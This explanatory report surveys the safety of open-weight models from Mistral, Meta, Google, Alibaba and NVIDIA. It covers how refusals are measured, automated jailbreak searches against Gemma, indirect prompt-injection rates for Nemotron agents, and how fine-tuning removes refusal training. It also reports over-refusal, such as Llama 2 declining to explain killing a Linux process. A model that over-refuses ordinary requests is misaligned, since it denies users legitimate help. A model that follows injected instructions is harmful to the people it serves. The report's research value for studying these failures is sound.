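*Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) describes Mistral's first model. Mistral made the instruction-following version by fine-tuning on public datasets, with "no proprietary data or training tricks", and called it a preliminary demonstration. The paper mentions no safety training, but a section on "front-facing applications" offers an optional four-sentence system prompt that begins "Always assist with care, respect, and truth" and tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical, prejudiced or negative content.

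With this prompt, the model declined all 175 unsafe requests in Mistral's test. Mistral gives no figure for the model without the prompt, so the test doesn't show how much the prompt contributed. The public datasets presumably included some refusals, since a four-sentence prompt would be unlikely to make a model refuse so reliably if it had never seen a refusal.

Mistral's safety prompt made its model slightly less useful, lowering its score on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of ten, from 6.84 to 6.58. Meta's longer safety prompt for Llama 2 lowered the Mistral model's score to 6.38. Jiang and colleagues also asked both companies' models how to kill a Linux process, which is a routine way to stop a program. With their own companies' safety prompts, Mistral's model explained the command, but Llama 2 refused on the grounds that harming processes was unethical. Both models answered correctly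 without the prompts. Meta's prompt therefore caused the over-refusal in this case, and a deployer could fix it by removing the prompt.

Meta used context distillation to train the effect of safety prompts into Llama 2's weights. Mistral kept its safety instructions in the system prompt, so each deployer could decide whether to use them and accept the drawbacks.

Jiang and colleagues also used the model as its own guard, asking it to classify prompts and answers as acceptable or as containing illegal activities, hateful or violent content, or unqualified advice. On a balanced set that Mistral had assembled, the results imply that the model accepted about 6 in 1,000 adversarial prompts and rejected about 44 in 1,000 ordinary ones. Mistral later launched a moderation service, built on its Ministral 8B model of October 2024, that scores text for nine kinds of harm. Kowatek's *Mistral AI takes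 on OpenAI with new moderation API*, a reposted press report, quotes the company as saying it believes that "system level guardrails are critical to protecting downstream deployments".

#### What the newer documents contain

Mistral's recent models are far more capable than its earlier ones, but it has not published more about their safety training. *Ministral 3* describes SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning but does not mention refusals or harmful requests. In the reinforcement learning for general tasks, another language model checks each answer against a list of criteria. Mistral's examples are faithfulness to the prompt and quality of the response. The benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics, code, images and chat, but not safety.

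Ministral 3 may still have learned to refuse. During SFT it was trained to match the token probabilities of Mistral Medium 3, a larger model that had already been through preference training, and it would have learned some of that model's refusals if the prompts elicited them. But Mistral hasn't described Medium 3's safety training either. Stanford CRFM scored that model zero on disclosure of the risks Mistral considered, the results of any risk tests, the measures taken in post-training, and whether those measures worked.

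Those zeros reflect a lack of disclosure, since under the index's rules a developer could have earned the point for post-training measures just by stating that it took none. Stanford CRFM found one commitment that concerns the models themselves. Mistral promises to stress-test its models during development for their ability to produce child sexual abuse material and to feed the findings back into training, but it publishes no results.

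Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, is the largest model in this group of documents. Mistral's governance page dates its release to 2 December 2025, classifies it as a general-purpose AI model and offers the documentation as a zip file. The European Open Source AI Index found no paper and no information about the fine-tuning data. The index also describes the model card as mainly about how to run the model, but its link for that card leads to another company's model, so that finding needs checking. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, the card for the copy that NVIDIA hosts, lists the training data as undisclosed. It says deployers need to do additional testing of both the component and the whole system, with data from their own use case.

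Mistral has become a little more open since then. In August 2026, Mistral (2026) published a summary of the training data for the smallest Ministral 3, which names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and describes the other public datasets in general terms. For safety, the main development has been better tools outside the model. According to ConductAtlas, Mistral offers moderation for Mistral Medium 3.5, released with open weights in April 2026, as a separate service on its platform. In August, Mistral released Shieldstral, which is free under the Apache 2.0 licence and, according to Mistral AI, needs only one graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. A company that runs its own models therefore no longer has to send its users' messages to Mistral to have them checked.

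#### Is this a reasonable way to do it?

Mistral's main reason is that the right policy depends on the product, which is also the reason it gives for not fixing a list of harms. It also sells to customers who want control. In an August 2026 post on regional hosting, Mistral argues that these customers need control over the model as well as over where it runs, which it calls "sovereign intelligence". The Linux example supports the argument, since a general safety rule made a model useless for an ordinary technical question.

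As with any permissive policy, the argument is weak for the few categories that are dangerous in almost any setting. It also doesn't explain the missing test results. Mistral could train its models lightly, say so, and publish how often they comply with harmful requests without a system prompt. Deployers would then know how much protection to add, which they now have to find out for themselves.

### Running the weights without the outer layers

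Mistral can enforce some of this on its own platform, where its *Additional Terms* allow it to monitor use of its products automatically. That monitoring doesn't cover people who download the weights and run them elsewhere. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers Ministral 3, Gemma 4 and most Qwen models, doesn't limit what people use a model for or require a guard model or a system prompt. An earlier research licence from Mistral had more requirements, but the duties it placed on people who distributed modified models were to mark them as modified and not to imply that Mistral had approved them.

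A person who runs the model at home can leave out the input check, the system prompt and the output check. This takes no skill or weight editing, because all three are separate from the model and somebody has to add them. Most people who leave them out mean no harm and just load the model and start typing.

Guard models and system prompts protect a company from its users, and users from the model's mistakes. They don't protect the public from the person who controls the computer an open-weight model runs on. Doubling the accuracy of Llama Guard 4 would not make a downloaded Llama model any harder to misuse, because the person running the model can choose not to install the guard.

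This matters most for Mistral, because it leaves the most to the outer layers. The 175 refusals from 2023 depended at least partly on a system prompt that any user could omit, and Mistral has published no comparable figure for Ministral 3 or Mistral Large 3, with or without a system prompt. Only outside tests can show how often those models refuse on their own.

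## Measuring the result

To measure how often a model refuses on its own, a tester sends it a fixed set of prompts without a guard model or a safety prompt, then has people or another model label the answers. The choice of prompts, the labels and the counting method can each change the resulting percentage by more than the difference between two competing models.

### Three rates

The **violation rate** is the share of harmful prompts that the model answers in a way that breaks the policy. The **false refusal rate** is the share of harmless prompts that it declines. The **attack success rate** is how often attempts to get a harmful answer succeed, usually with prompts disguised to get past the safety training.

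Suppose a tester sends three hypothetical models 200 plain harmful prompts, 200 disguised versions of them, and 200 harmless prompts that look harmful, like the question about recognising a fake bank email:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful prompts answered | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| **Violation rate** | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Disguised prompts answered | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| **Attack success rate** | 25% | 10% | 0% |
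| Harmless prompts refused | 10 | 60 | 200 |
| **False refusal rate** | 5% | 30% | 100% |

Model C has a violation rate of zero because it refuses everything, and a model that answered everything would have a false refusal rate of zero. Model B is safer than Model A but refuses six times as many harmless questions, which a developer could hide by publishing only the first two rates.

This happens with real models too. *ACTR* (2026) describes a method for making reasoning models safer in many languages by training only selected neurons, which are individual units of the network. For comparison, the experiment also trained randomly chosen neurons. In the table, the AdvBench-X and MultiJail columns give the percentage of harmful answers, and the last two columns give refusals on XSTest:

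| Model | Extra training | AdvBench-X | MultiJail | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 10.3 | 15.5 | 4.4 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Random neurons | 1.3 | 1.9 | 52.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Selected neurons | 0.4 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 89.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B | None | 2.3 | 7.9 | 4.8 | 82.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | Random neurons | 1.1 | 1.9 | 46.8 | 83.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | Selected neurons | 0.9 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 89.0 |

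Random neurons reduce harmful answers almost as much as selected ones, but they also make Qwen3-8B refuse half of the harmless prompts.

An answer can also be neither a refusal nor a violation. In reply to the bank request, a model might misread the question, write nonsense, or explain how such emails deceive people. A tester who counts every answer except a refusal as a violation will overstate the violation rate.

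The attack success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of working, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. Two studies of the same model can therefore correctly report 10% and 65% if one measures single attempts and the other counts any success in ten.

Small test sets make all three rates imprecise. If a model gives no harmful answers to 200 prompts, its true violation rate could still be as high as 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. For a model with millions of users, the difference between 0% and 1.5% is large.

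### What the developers publish

Meta set the best example with Llama 3 in 2024. It charted violation rates and false refusal rates together, for several languages and beside competing models, so readers could see whether a model achieved a low violation rate by refusing too many harmless requests. However, Meta used its own prompts and did not name the competitors, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. Most results appear in bar charts, with few exact figures in the text.

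Google reports "minimal policy violations" for Gemma 4 in tests without filters, but gives no figures. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes automated and human evaluations of answers to text and images, and reports major improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety. It doesn't say how many prompts were used or what share were disguised.

The "alignment" benchmarks in Alibaba's Qwen3 report measure how well the models follow instructions and write, not what they refuse. Alibaba's most useful figures come from a later experiment with Qwen3-4B, in which the standard model gave safe answers to only 44% to 65% of harmful prompts, depending on the mode and the judge. Alibaba published those figures to show how much extra training helped, which may be why it reported such low scores.

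Mistral published its test of 175 unsafe prompts in 2023 and has no comparable result for Ministral 3.

NVIDIA explains its safety training in more detail than the other developers, but publishes almost nothing about how well it worked. It evaluated Nemotron 3 Super on general knowledge, reasoning, agentic tasks, instruction following, long documents and multilingual ability. None of the benchmarks in the results table measures refusals, although two of the model's reinforcement learning environments were about safety.

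In the model card for Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA (2026) names two datasets it used to evaluate content safety but gives no scores. One is Nemotron Content Safety v2. The other is an internal dataset that probably concerns the sexualisation of minors, although the wording is unclear. NVIDIA also took prompts for its SFT data from Nemotron Content Safety v2, so a score on it would be weak evidence of safety unless NVIDIA had kept the test prompts out of the training data.

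Unlike the technical report, the card names the models that NVIDIA used to generate its synthetic safety data: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, NVIDIA's own Nemotron Nano 9B v2, and Gemma 3 4B. In the card, NVIDIA also warns that the model follows instructions so readily that hostile text may influence it, and that in some agent systems a bypass could let an attacker run code remotely. It advises deployers to add guardrails. The warning is useful, but it doesn't include how often such attacks succeed.

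A separate card from NVIDIA (2026) covers a compressed version of the same model, and its benchmark table has no safety row either. Hugging Face counted about 1.66 million downloads of that version in a month.

### The transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores AI companies on what they disclose. It uses 100 indicators and covers 13 companies, including Alibaba for the first time, according to the project's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). NVIDIA is not included. This third edition, from December 2025, is still the latest.

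The average transparency score fell from 58 to 41 out of 100, according to the blog post *Do know about the AI transparency index?*. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, while Alibaba scored 26. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presents the fall as the industry withholding key information. That is probably part of the explanation, but Stanford CRFM also changed the indicators and made several stricter, which accounts for some of the fall.

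The clearest result on mitigations for these five developers is that Mistral scored zero for both its post-training measures and their effectiveness. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* shows how strict the marking is. The first 16 indicators all concern training data, and Alibaba earns a point on only three of them. Alibaba reported labelling 30 trillion tokens for safety and other qualities, but it earned no point for data processing because it did not describe the specific methods.

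The index measures disclosure, not safety, so a company could score well by publishing terrible test results. It also predates Gemma 4, Nemotron 3 Super and Meta's Muse models. Still, it supports the conclusion that companies that publish a model's weights don't necessarily publish how they made the model safe. Outsiders can test the weights themselves, which makes up for some of the missing information.

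### Four generations of Gemma

Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, did this for one model from each Gemma generation. The test used an automatic search for prompts that get harmful answers:

1. The search starts from the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public benchmark, which fall into seven categories such as cybercrime and misinformation.
2. A program disguises them, choosing from six strategies and six ways of encoding the text, and sends them to the model.
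3. A judge, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, labels each answer. A refusal scores 0. A relevant but harmless answer scores 0.3, a harmful answer that misses the request 0.7, and a harmful answer to the request 1.
4. For each combination of strategy, encoding and category, the program keeps the highest-scoring attack. It then alters and combines the kept attacks to make new ones, for 200 rounds of 50.

An attack succeeds if its final score is at least 0.7. The search keeps only the best attack it finds for each combination, and the attack success rate is the share of these kept attacks that succeed. A rate of 33.7% therefore means that the search found a working attack for about a third of the combinations, not that a third of all attempts worked.

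Mitra ran the search three times on each model, with a different random seed each time. The table gives averages over the three runs, except for the plain requests, which Mitra sent once:

| | Gemma 1 (7B) | Gemma 2 (9B) | Gemma 3 (12B) | Gemma 4 (31B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack success rate** | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Standard deviation between runs | 3.7 | 10.6 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Plain requests, without the search | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
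| Cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |
| Copyright | 20.4% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Chemical and biological | 13.0% | 7.4% | 15.7% | 0.0% |
| Answers that were not refusals | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |

Gemma 3 was the easiest model to attack, and Gemma 4 was the hardest. The same was true with plain requests, so the pattern doesn't depend entirely on the search. The results fit Google's claim that Gemma 4 is much safer than Gemma 3, but they don't fit the assumption that each generation improves on the last.

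The categories also help explain how these results fit with Google's "minimal policy violations". Gemma 4's remaining weaknesses are misinformation and copyright, and neither is among the five kinds of content listed in Google's safety policies. The search found almost nothing in the categories that Google's "dangerous content" would cover, such as cybercrime and chemical weapons. Gemma 4 could therefore follow Google's policy closely and still write misinformation for half of the combinations.

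Attacks developed against one model generation seldom worked on another. When Mitra replayed each set of attacks on the other three models, between 1.4% and 7.9% succeeded. Attacks found on Gemma 3 worked on Gemma 4 2.4% of the time, compared with 12.3% for attacks developed against Gemma 4. A developer who tests a new model with jailbreaks found on an older one will therefore probably overestimate the new model's safety.

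#### The error in the first version

Mitra published a corrected version in November 2026. The first version counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, so it reported the last row of the table as the attack success rate. Those figures are two to three times too high overall, and six to sixteen times too high for replayed attacks, because most of the non-refusals there were harmless. For copyright, the first version reported 100% in every generation, while the corrected rates range from 16% to 34%.

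Both versions put the four models in the same order, but a reader of the first would have concluded that two-thirds of the attacks on Gemma 3 produced harmful text, when the correct figure is one-third.

#### What three runs can show

None of the differences between the models is statistically significant. Every run on Gemma 3 had a higher rate (32.9–35.2%) than every run on Gemma 2 (9.7–30.6%) or Gemma 4 (7.5–14.8%). This is the clearest separation possible, but 2 of the 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three separate the high runs from the low ones completely, so chance alone would produce such a result 10% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold. The first version reported probabilities of about 3% because of a programming error.

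More runs would help, because single runs vary a lot. For copyright on Gemma 4, the rates in the three runs were 2.8%, 69.4% and 2.8%, so the average of 25% is far from all of them.

Model size is a bigger problem because the models grow from 7 to 31 billion parameters, so Gemma 4's lead could come from its size, its newer training, or both. Google also makes a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, and comparing it with the Gemma 3 of the same size would have largely separated the effects of size and training.

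Mitra suggests that Gemma 3 got worse because it was the first of these models to accept images, and the change may have disrupted refusals learned from text. Gemma 4 also accepts images and did best, so accepting images doesn't always have this effect. Mitra lists other possible causes: the data mix, changes to RLHF or DPO, and a better model's greater ability to follow a complicated attack. Google hasn't published enough about Gemma 3's safety training to tell which explanation is right.

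### Judging the answers

Mitra's rates also depend on an 8-billion-parameter judge. To check that judge, Mitra gave 52 of the answers to a larger judge, Llama 3.1 70B. The small judge had labelled 46 of them harmful, and the large one agreed on 34 (74%). It confirmed 18 of 21 labels for cybercrime, 6 of 9 for misinformation and 5 of 10 for copyright.

Gemma 4's successes were almost all in misinformation and copyright, where the small judge's labels were least reliable. Its true rate may therefore be further below the measured 12.3% than Gemma 3's is below its measured 33.7%, which would widen the gap between the two models. This is only a guess, because there are so few answers in each category.

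The two judges agreed 96% of the time on whether an answer was a refusal. On harmfulness, their agreement was only slightly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.15 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). That figure understates their agreement, because Mitra chose answers with high scores, and kappa tends to be low when nearly every item has the same label. This selection also means the check can't measure how much harmful text the small judge missed. Both judges are Llama models, so they may make some of the same mistakes.

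Judge errors matter most when violations are rare. If 10 of a model's 1,000 answers are harmful, a judge that catches nine of them but also flags 2% of the safe answers will report about 29 violations, of which about 20 are false alarms. The same judge would give a perfectly safe model a violation rate of 2%. Differences of a point or two between good models are therefore often due to judge error.

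One remedy is to use several judges. The *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) tests 31 models from 11 companies, including Google, Alibaba, Mistral and Meta but not NVIDIA. Three models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI vote on each answer, so none of those four companies has its own model as a judge. People decide cases that have no majority or are flagged as uncertain. Because three models choosing only between "safe" and "unsafe" always produce a majority, people will mostly see flagged cases.

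Even the label "refusal" can be unclear. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B refused 96.5% of a set of harmful requests but that only 94.8% of its answers were safe. At least 1.7% of the answers must have counted as both refusals and unsafe. For example, a model might apologize first and then write the bank email anyway. A tester who searches for phrases like "I can't help" would count that answer as a success for the safety training.

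### Comparing the families

The same set of results also shows why scores from different studies shouldn't go in one table. Qwen3-8B gave safe answers to 99.0% of the plain harmful requests in AdvBench, or 97.3% with its reasoning mode on. The judge was Alibaba's own Qwen3Guard. *ACTR* found 10.3% harmful answers from the same model on AdvBench-X, and the model failed to refuse 23% of the harmful prompts in XSTest. So Qwen3-8B's failure rate is 1%, 10% or 23%, depending on the test. (The last figure includes answers that were neither refusals nor harmful.)

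Two models are easier to compare when they are tested on the same prompts. In *ACTR*, Gemma 4 12B gave fewer harmful answers than Qwen3-8B before any extra training: 2.3% against 10.3% on AdvBench-X, and 7.9% against 15.5% on MultiJail. On XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, their false refusal rates were 4.8% and 4.4%, a difference of one prompt, so Gemma didn't get its better results by being quicker to refuse in general. But Gemma is larger and about a year newer, so these results are weak evidence on whether Google's method is better than Alibaba's.

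*LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (2025) tests how often models, including Llama and Mistral, refuse requests for malicious software. Llama 3.3 70B refused only 25.3% of the undisguised requests, and the July 2024 version of Mistral Large refused 32.2%. Across 11 kinds of disguise, Mistral's average refusal rate fell slightly, to 29.8%, but Llama's rose to 40.0%, probably because some disguises make a request look more suspicious. Llama refused 97% of the prompts with one disguise and about 20% with another, so its average depends heavily on which disguises the test includes.

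*aiXamine* (2026) ranks the same Llama model first among open-weight models for avoiding over-refusal. Given the malware result, this is more likely because Llama 3.3 is permissive, at least about code, than because it is well calibrated.

Gemma 4 31B scored 75.2 on the same study's test of adversarial robustness, the highest of the open-weight models. Most hosted models scored between 61 and 72, and only Gemini 3 did better than Gemma. Part of the test measures whether a model still gets ordinary language tasks right when someone has altered the wording, so the scores don't reflect refusals alone.

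#### Nemotron as an agent

For Nemotron 3 Ultra, the best outside evidence concerns agents. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) proposes a way to search automatically for a protective harness, the software around a model that controls how it uses its tools. The experiment first tested Ultra without added defences, then with a harness for each of three domains. Direct attacks presumably come from the user, and indirect ones from material that the agent reads:

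| Domain | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 74.3% → 5.7% | 54.3% → 14.3% | 80.0% → 90.0% |
| Finance | 80.0% → 0% | 48.6% → 0% | 96.7% → 90.0% |
| Telecom | 57.1% → 2.9% | 42.9% → 11.4% | 86.7% → 90.0% |
| Average | 70.5% → 2.9% | 48.6% → 8.6% | 87.8% → 90.0% |

Without a harness, Ultra was among the most vulnerable models in the study, even though it learned from a teacher model trained specifically to resist indirect attacks. NVIDIA evaluated that teacher with the same automatic check it used in training, but its table comparing Ultra with its teachers has no row for safety. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the teacher failed to learn the skill, Ultra failed to learn it from the teacher, or the skill didn't carry over to new attacks. Ultra might have done even worse without that training.

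The numbers are rough, because each average covers only 105 attacks of each kind. Even with a margin of error of nine or ten points either way, Ultra would still follow more than a third of the indirect attacks. The last column serves the same purpose as a false refusal rate, since a harness could stop every attack by blocking every action. The fall in finance amounts to two tasks out of 30, a small loss compared with the benefit of stopping all 70 attacks in that domain.

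## Why changing the weights undoes safety training

Every result in the previous section describes a model as its developer released it. Once someone trains the weights further, those figures no longer apply, and the new copy often refuses much less. Some people retrain a model for this purpose, while others only want a better customer-service assistant and never check whether it still refuses. The way developers teach refusals explains much of this drop.

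### The knowledge stays in the model

Training a model to refuse the fake bank email makes the email an unlikely answer, but the model keeps its ability to imitate how banks write to their customers and to sound urgent, because nothing in the SFT loss, the DPO loss or a safety reward requires removing that ability. Later training therefore only has to make the old answer likely again, which is much easier than teaching a model to write persuasive English. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier description of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath.

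In one experiment, they tested this idea on a model that had learned some biology related to weapons. They applied circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the model's internal processing of a chosen subject, and the model then did badly on questions about that subject. When they trained it further on unrelated text, the suppression quickly stopped working. The model can't have learned the biology from that text, so it must still have had the knowledge. A second model, which had read almost nothing about the subject during pre-training, did not improve after the same training.

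Ordinary refusal training isn't designed to remove knowledge, so it should leave more of it behind than circuit breaking does. But this explanation suits dangerous facts better than other kinds of harm, because a model needs no special knowledge to write an insult, only a tendency to comply.

### The first few words of an answer

The probability that a model writes a particular harmful answer $h$ to a prompt $x$ is a product of two parts:

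$$p(h\mid x)=p(h_1\mid x)\times p(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Here $h_1$ is the first token of the answer and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Suppose a base model begins the fake bank email 60% of the time and finishes 90% of the emails it begins, so it writes the whole email 54% of the time. Safety training can reduce this to 0.9% by cutting the first probability to 1% and leaving the second unchanged. The model now looks very safe, but any later training that restores the first probability will make it write the whole email as often as before.

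*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer. The paper compared Llama 2 7B and an early 7-billion-parameter Gemma with their base models, token by token, on harmful answers. The probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. Llama 2 began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable".

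Qi and colleagues then gave the base models, which had received no safety training, the opening words of a refusal and let them continue. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2% and 16% for Llama 2, depending on the opening, and from 85.4% to between 1% and 14% for Gemma. A few opening words therefore achieved most of the reduction in harmful answers that safety training does.

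The training methods explain why the effect is so shallow. People writing SFT examples don't naturally start the bank email and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to refuse immediately almost never starts the email, so there is almost nothing to penalise. The KL penalty probably contributes too, because it favours the smallest change that earns the reward.

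Models unlearn refusals quickly for the same reason they learn them quickly. When a safety-trained model is fine-tuned on an answer it would normally refuse to give, it assigns the first tokens a much lower probability than the later ones, so the first tokens have the highest loss and cause the largest changes to the weights. Qi and colleagues measured this in Llama 2.

To test whether deeper safety training would help, Qi and colleagues gave Llama 2 another round of training that included 256 examples in which a harmful answer begins and then turns into a refusal. When given the start of a harmful answer, the original model continued it 42% to 57% of the time, and the retrained model 3% to 5%. Retraining lowered the model's rating for general helpfulness only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The retrained model also lost less safety when fine-tuned on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful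 data still undid its refusals, which suggests that shallow safety training is only part of the problem.

Newer work supports this picture, with one complication. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that staged preference training suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard DPO, including well past the opening. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal signs of recognising harm become clearer the further it gets into a harmful answer, so the model seems to detect the harm without acting on it.

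Qi and colleagues studied models that answer immediately. Models such as Nemotron 3 Super usually write a reasoning trace first, which might spread the decision to refuse over hundreds of tokens. Repeating the measurements on these models would show whether it does.

### Inside the network and outside the model

According to earlier research, refusal also depends on a small part of a model's internal structure. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds on that research.

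Guard models and monitoring aren't part of the weights, so nothing outside the model catches a failure. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) and *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) both stress this loss of control.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) make a rare comparison between open-weight models and a hosted one. They fine-tuned two open-weight models and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on the same harmless data. The open-weight models became more harmful, while GPT-4o-mini became less harmful. They suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures during fine-tuning or when the model answers. The fine-tuning log mentioned a safety evaluation, and OpenAI flagged their account during the tests. They couldn't see what OpenAI had done, so the comparison doesn't show which measure made the difference.

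### What harmless fine-tuning does

The open-weight half of that study is one of the more careful measurements of accidental safety loss. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two general question-and-answer datasets, each with 14,624 pairs and no safety-related questions. They trained each model on each dataset five times with different random seeds, and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data. With a further set of runs on Llama, this produced 150 fine-tuned versions. They gave each version 440 harmful requests in 44 categories, and another language model judged whether it had complied.

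Harmfulness rose substantially for every combination of model and data, though the amount depended partly on the random seed. After four passes over one of the collections, Llama complied with between 73% and 82% of the requests across seeds. A company that fine-tunes and tests a model only once could therefore easily misjudge the damage by several percentage points.

In the further runs, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions but replaced the answers with Llama's own. Harmfulness rose only slightly by the end of training, and it fell after one pass over one collection. They conclude that new content or a new format increases harmfulness, not the mechanics of fine-tuning.

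Fraser and colleagues call both models instruction-tuned, but their links lead to the base versions. If they used those, some of the increase may come from teaching a base model to follow requests of any kind, including harmful ones. Training the model on its own rambling answers wouldn't have taught it to follow requests. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in Mistral 7B. The unmodified base model scored 0.31 for harmfulness and the instruction-following version 0.64, probably because the base model follows instructions poorly.

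Qi and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with models that clearly had safety training. Fine-tuning Llama 2 to summarise conversations raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. Training it to write database queries raised the rate to 15.4%, and training it on school mathematics raised it to only 3.3%. So fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken real refusals, but the size of the effect varies greatly with the data.

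#### Reasoning data

Mathematics and code with long reasoning traces are now among the most common fine-tuning data. Zhu and colleagues trained several instruction-following models on such data and tested them on 300 harmful requests. They also checked the models' reasoning with GPQA's science questions and a mathematics competition:

| Model | Training examples | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | GPQA before | GPQA after |
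|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10,000 | 10.0% | 20.3% | 29.7 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10,000 | 13.3% | 25.3% | 33.3 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, first run | 24,000 | 7.0% | 6.3% | 38.4 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, second run | 10,000 | 7.0% | 4.7% | 38.4 | 44.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24,337 | 12.7% | 5.0% | 28.8 | 28.8 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 24,337 | 34.0% | 30.7% | 41.5 | 19.0 |

Harmful answers roughly doubled in the two smaller Qwen models and did not rise in the others, so training on harmless reasoning data can make a model less safe but does not always do so. Ministral's result is less reassuring than it looks, because its science score fell by more than half. A model that has lost that much ability may give fewer harmful answers because it gives fewer competent answers of any kind.

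Another limitation is that Zhu and colleagues trained each model only once, apart from two differently configured runs on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. The increases of 10 and 12 points are only slightly larger than the nine-point spread between random seeds that Fraser and colleagues saw in their most extreme case. The result is somewhat more credible because two sizes of Qwen moved in the same direction by similar amounts.

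Zhu and colleagues also trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the models' internal states. After fine-tuning, a probe could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy. A second probe, which had been able to predict whether the model would refuse, now did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model still recognises harm but has stopped acting reliably on it, which fits the finding in *Any-Depth Alignment*. (Their introduction says that the refusal rate itself fell to chance level. That can't be right if 75% to 80% of the answers were still harmless, so they probably mean the probe's accuracy.)

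#### Fine-tuning that protects refusals

A company can use training methods that help preserve a model's refusals. Zhu and colleagues added a penalty for shifting the model's internal representation of refusing, which brought harmful answers back to 10.0% and 11.3% in the two smaller Qwen models. Qi and colleagues limited how far training could change the first five tokens of an answer. For Llama 2 trained on summaries, this reduced harmful answers from 23.4% to 3.2% and barely changed the quality of the summaries.

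Researchers still disagree on why harmless data causes the loss. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) mentions two explanations from earlier work, that safety training is brittle or that the original model is hard to change and tends to return to its old behaviour. Either way, these methods protect only people who choose to use them. They would suit a company that sells fine-tuning as a hosted service, because it controls the training, but someone with the weights can use ordinary fine-tuning instead.

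### Whether one developer's training lasts longer

Hossain and colleagues provide the broadest comparison. They tested 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For each kind, they searched for the version of it that produced the most harmful answers, counting only versions that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. They rated harmfulness with StrongREJECT, from 0 to 1 (most harmful).

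After malicious changes, the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had similar scores, with averages between 0.82 and 0.85 and worst cases between 0.86 and 0.90. Mistral 7B ended up close to the Llama models, even though its refusals had been much weaker at the start. In a smaller test, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, so these larger models were no safer.

Post-training may affect durability, but the direction differed between model families. After malicious changes, post-trained Qwen3-4B had an average harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for its base model, and other sizes of Qwen3 showed a similar pattern. Post-trained Llama 3 models usually ended up slightly more harmful than their base models. Hossain and colleagues read some of the answers and found that base and post-trained Llama models refused about equally often, but the post-trained ones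 wrote better harmful answers. Post-trained Qwen models refused more often than their base models and also wrote worse harmful answers, so part of their apparent durability came from lower answer quality rather than stronger refusals.

Qi and colleagues' results seem to favour Google at first. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after the same fine-tuning of both models:

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B |
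|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Conversation summaries | 23.4 | 2.0 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 2.8 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Harmful answers | 88.9 | 81.6 |

Gemma kept its refusals after fine-tuning on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data removed them almost as completely as it removed Llama 2's. The difference between the two models on harmless data can't be attributed to Google's safety training, because they also differ in age, pre-training data and the rest of their post-training. Zhu and colleagues' comparison of Qwen, Gemma and Ministral has the same weakness, and they also used more than twice as much data for Gemma and Ministral as for the smaller Qwen models.

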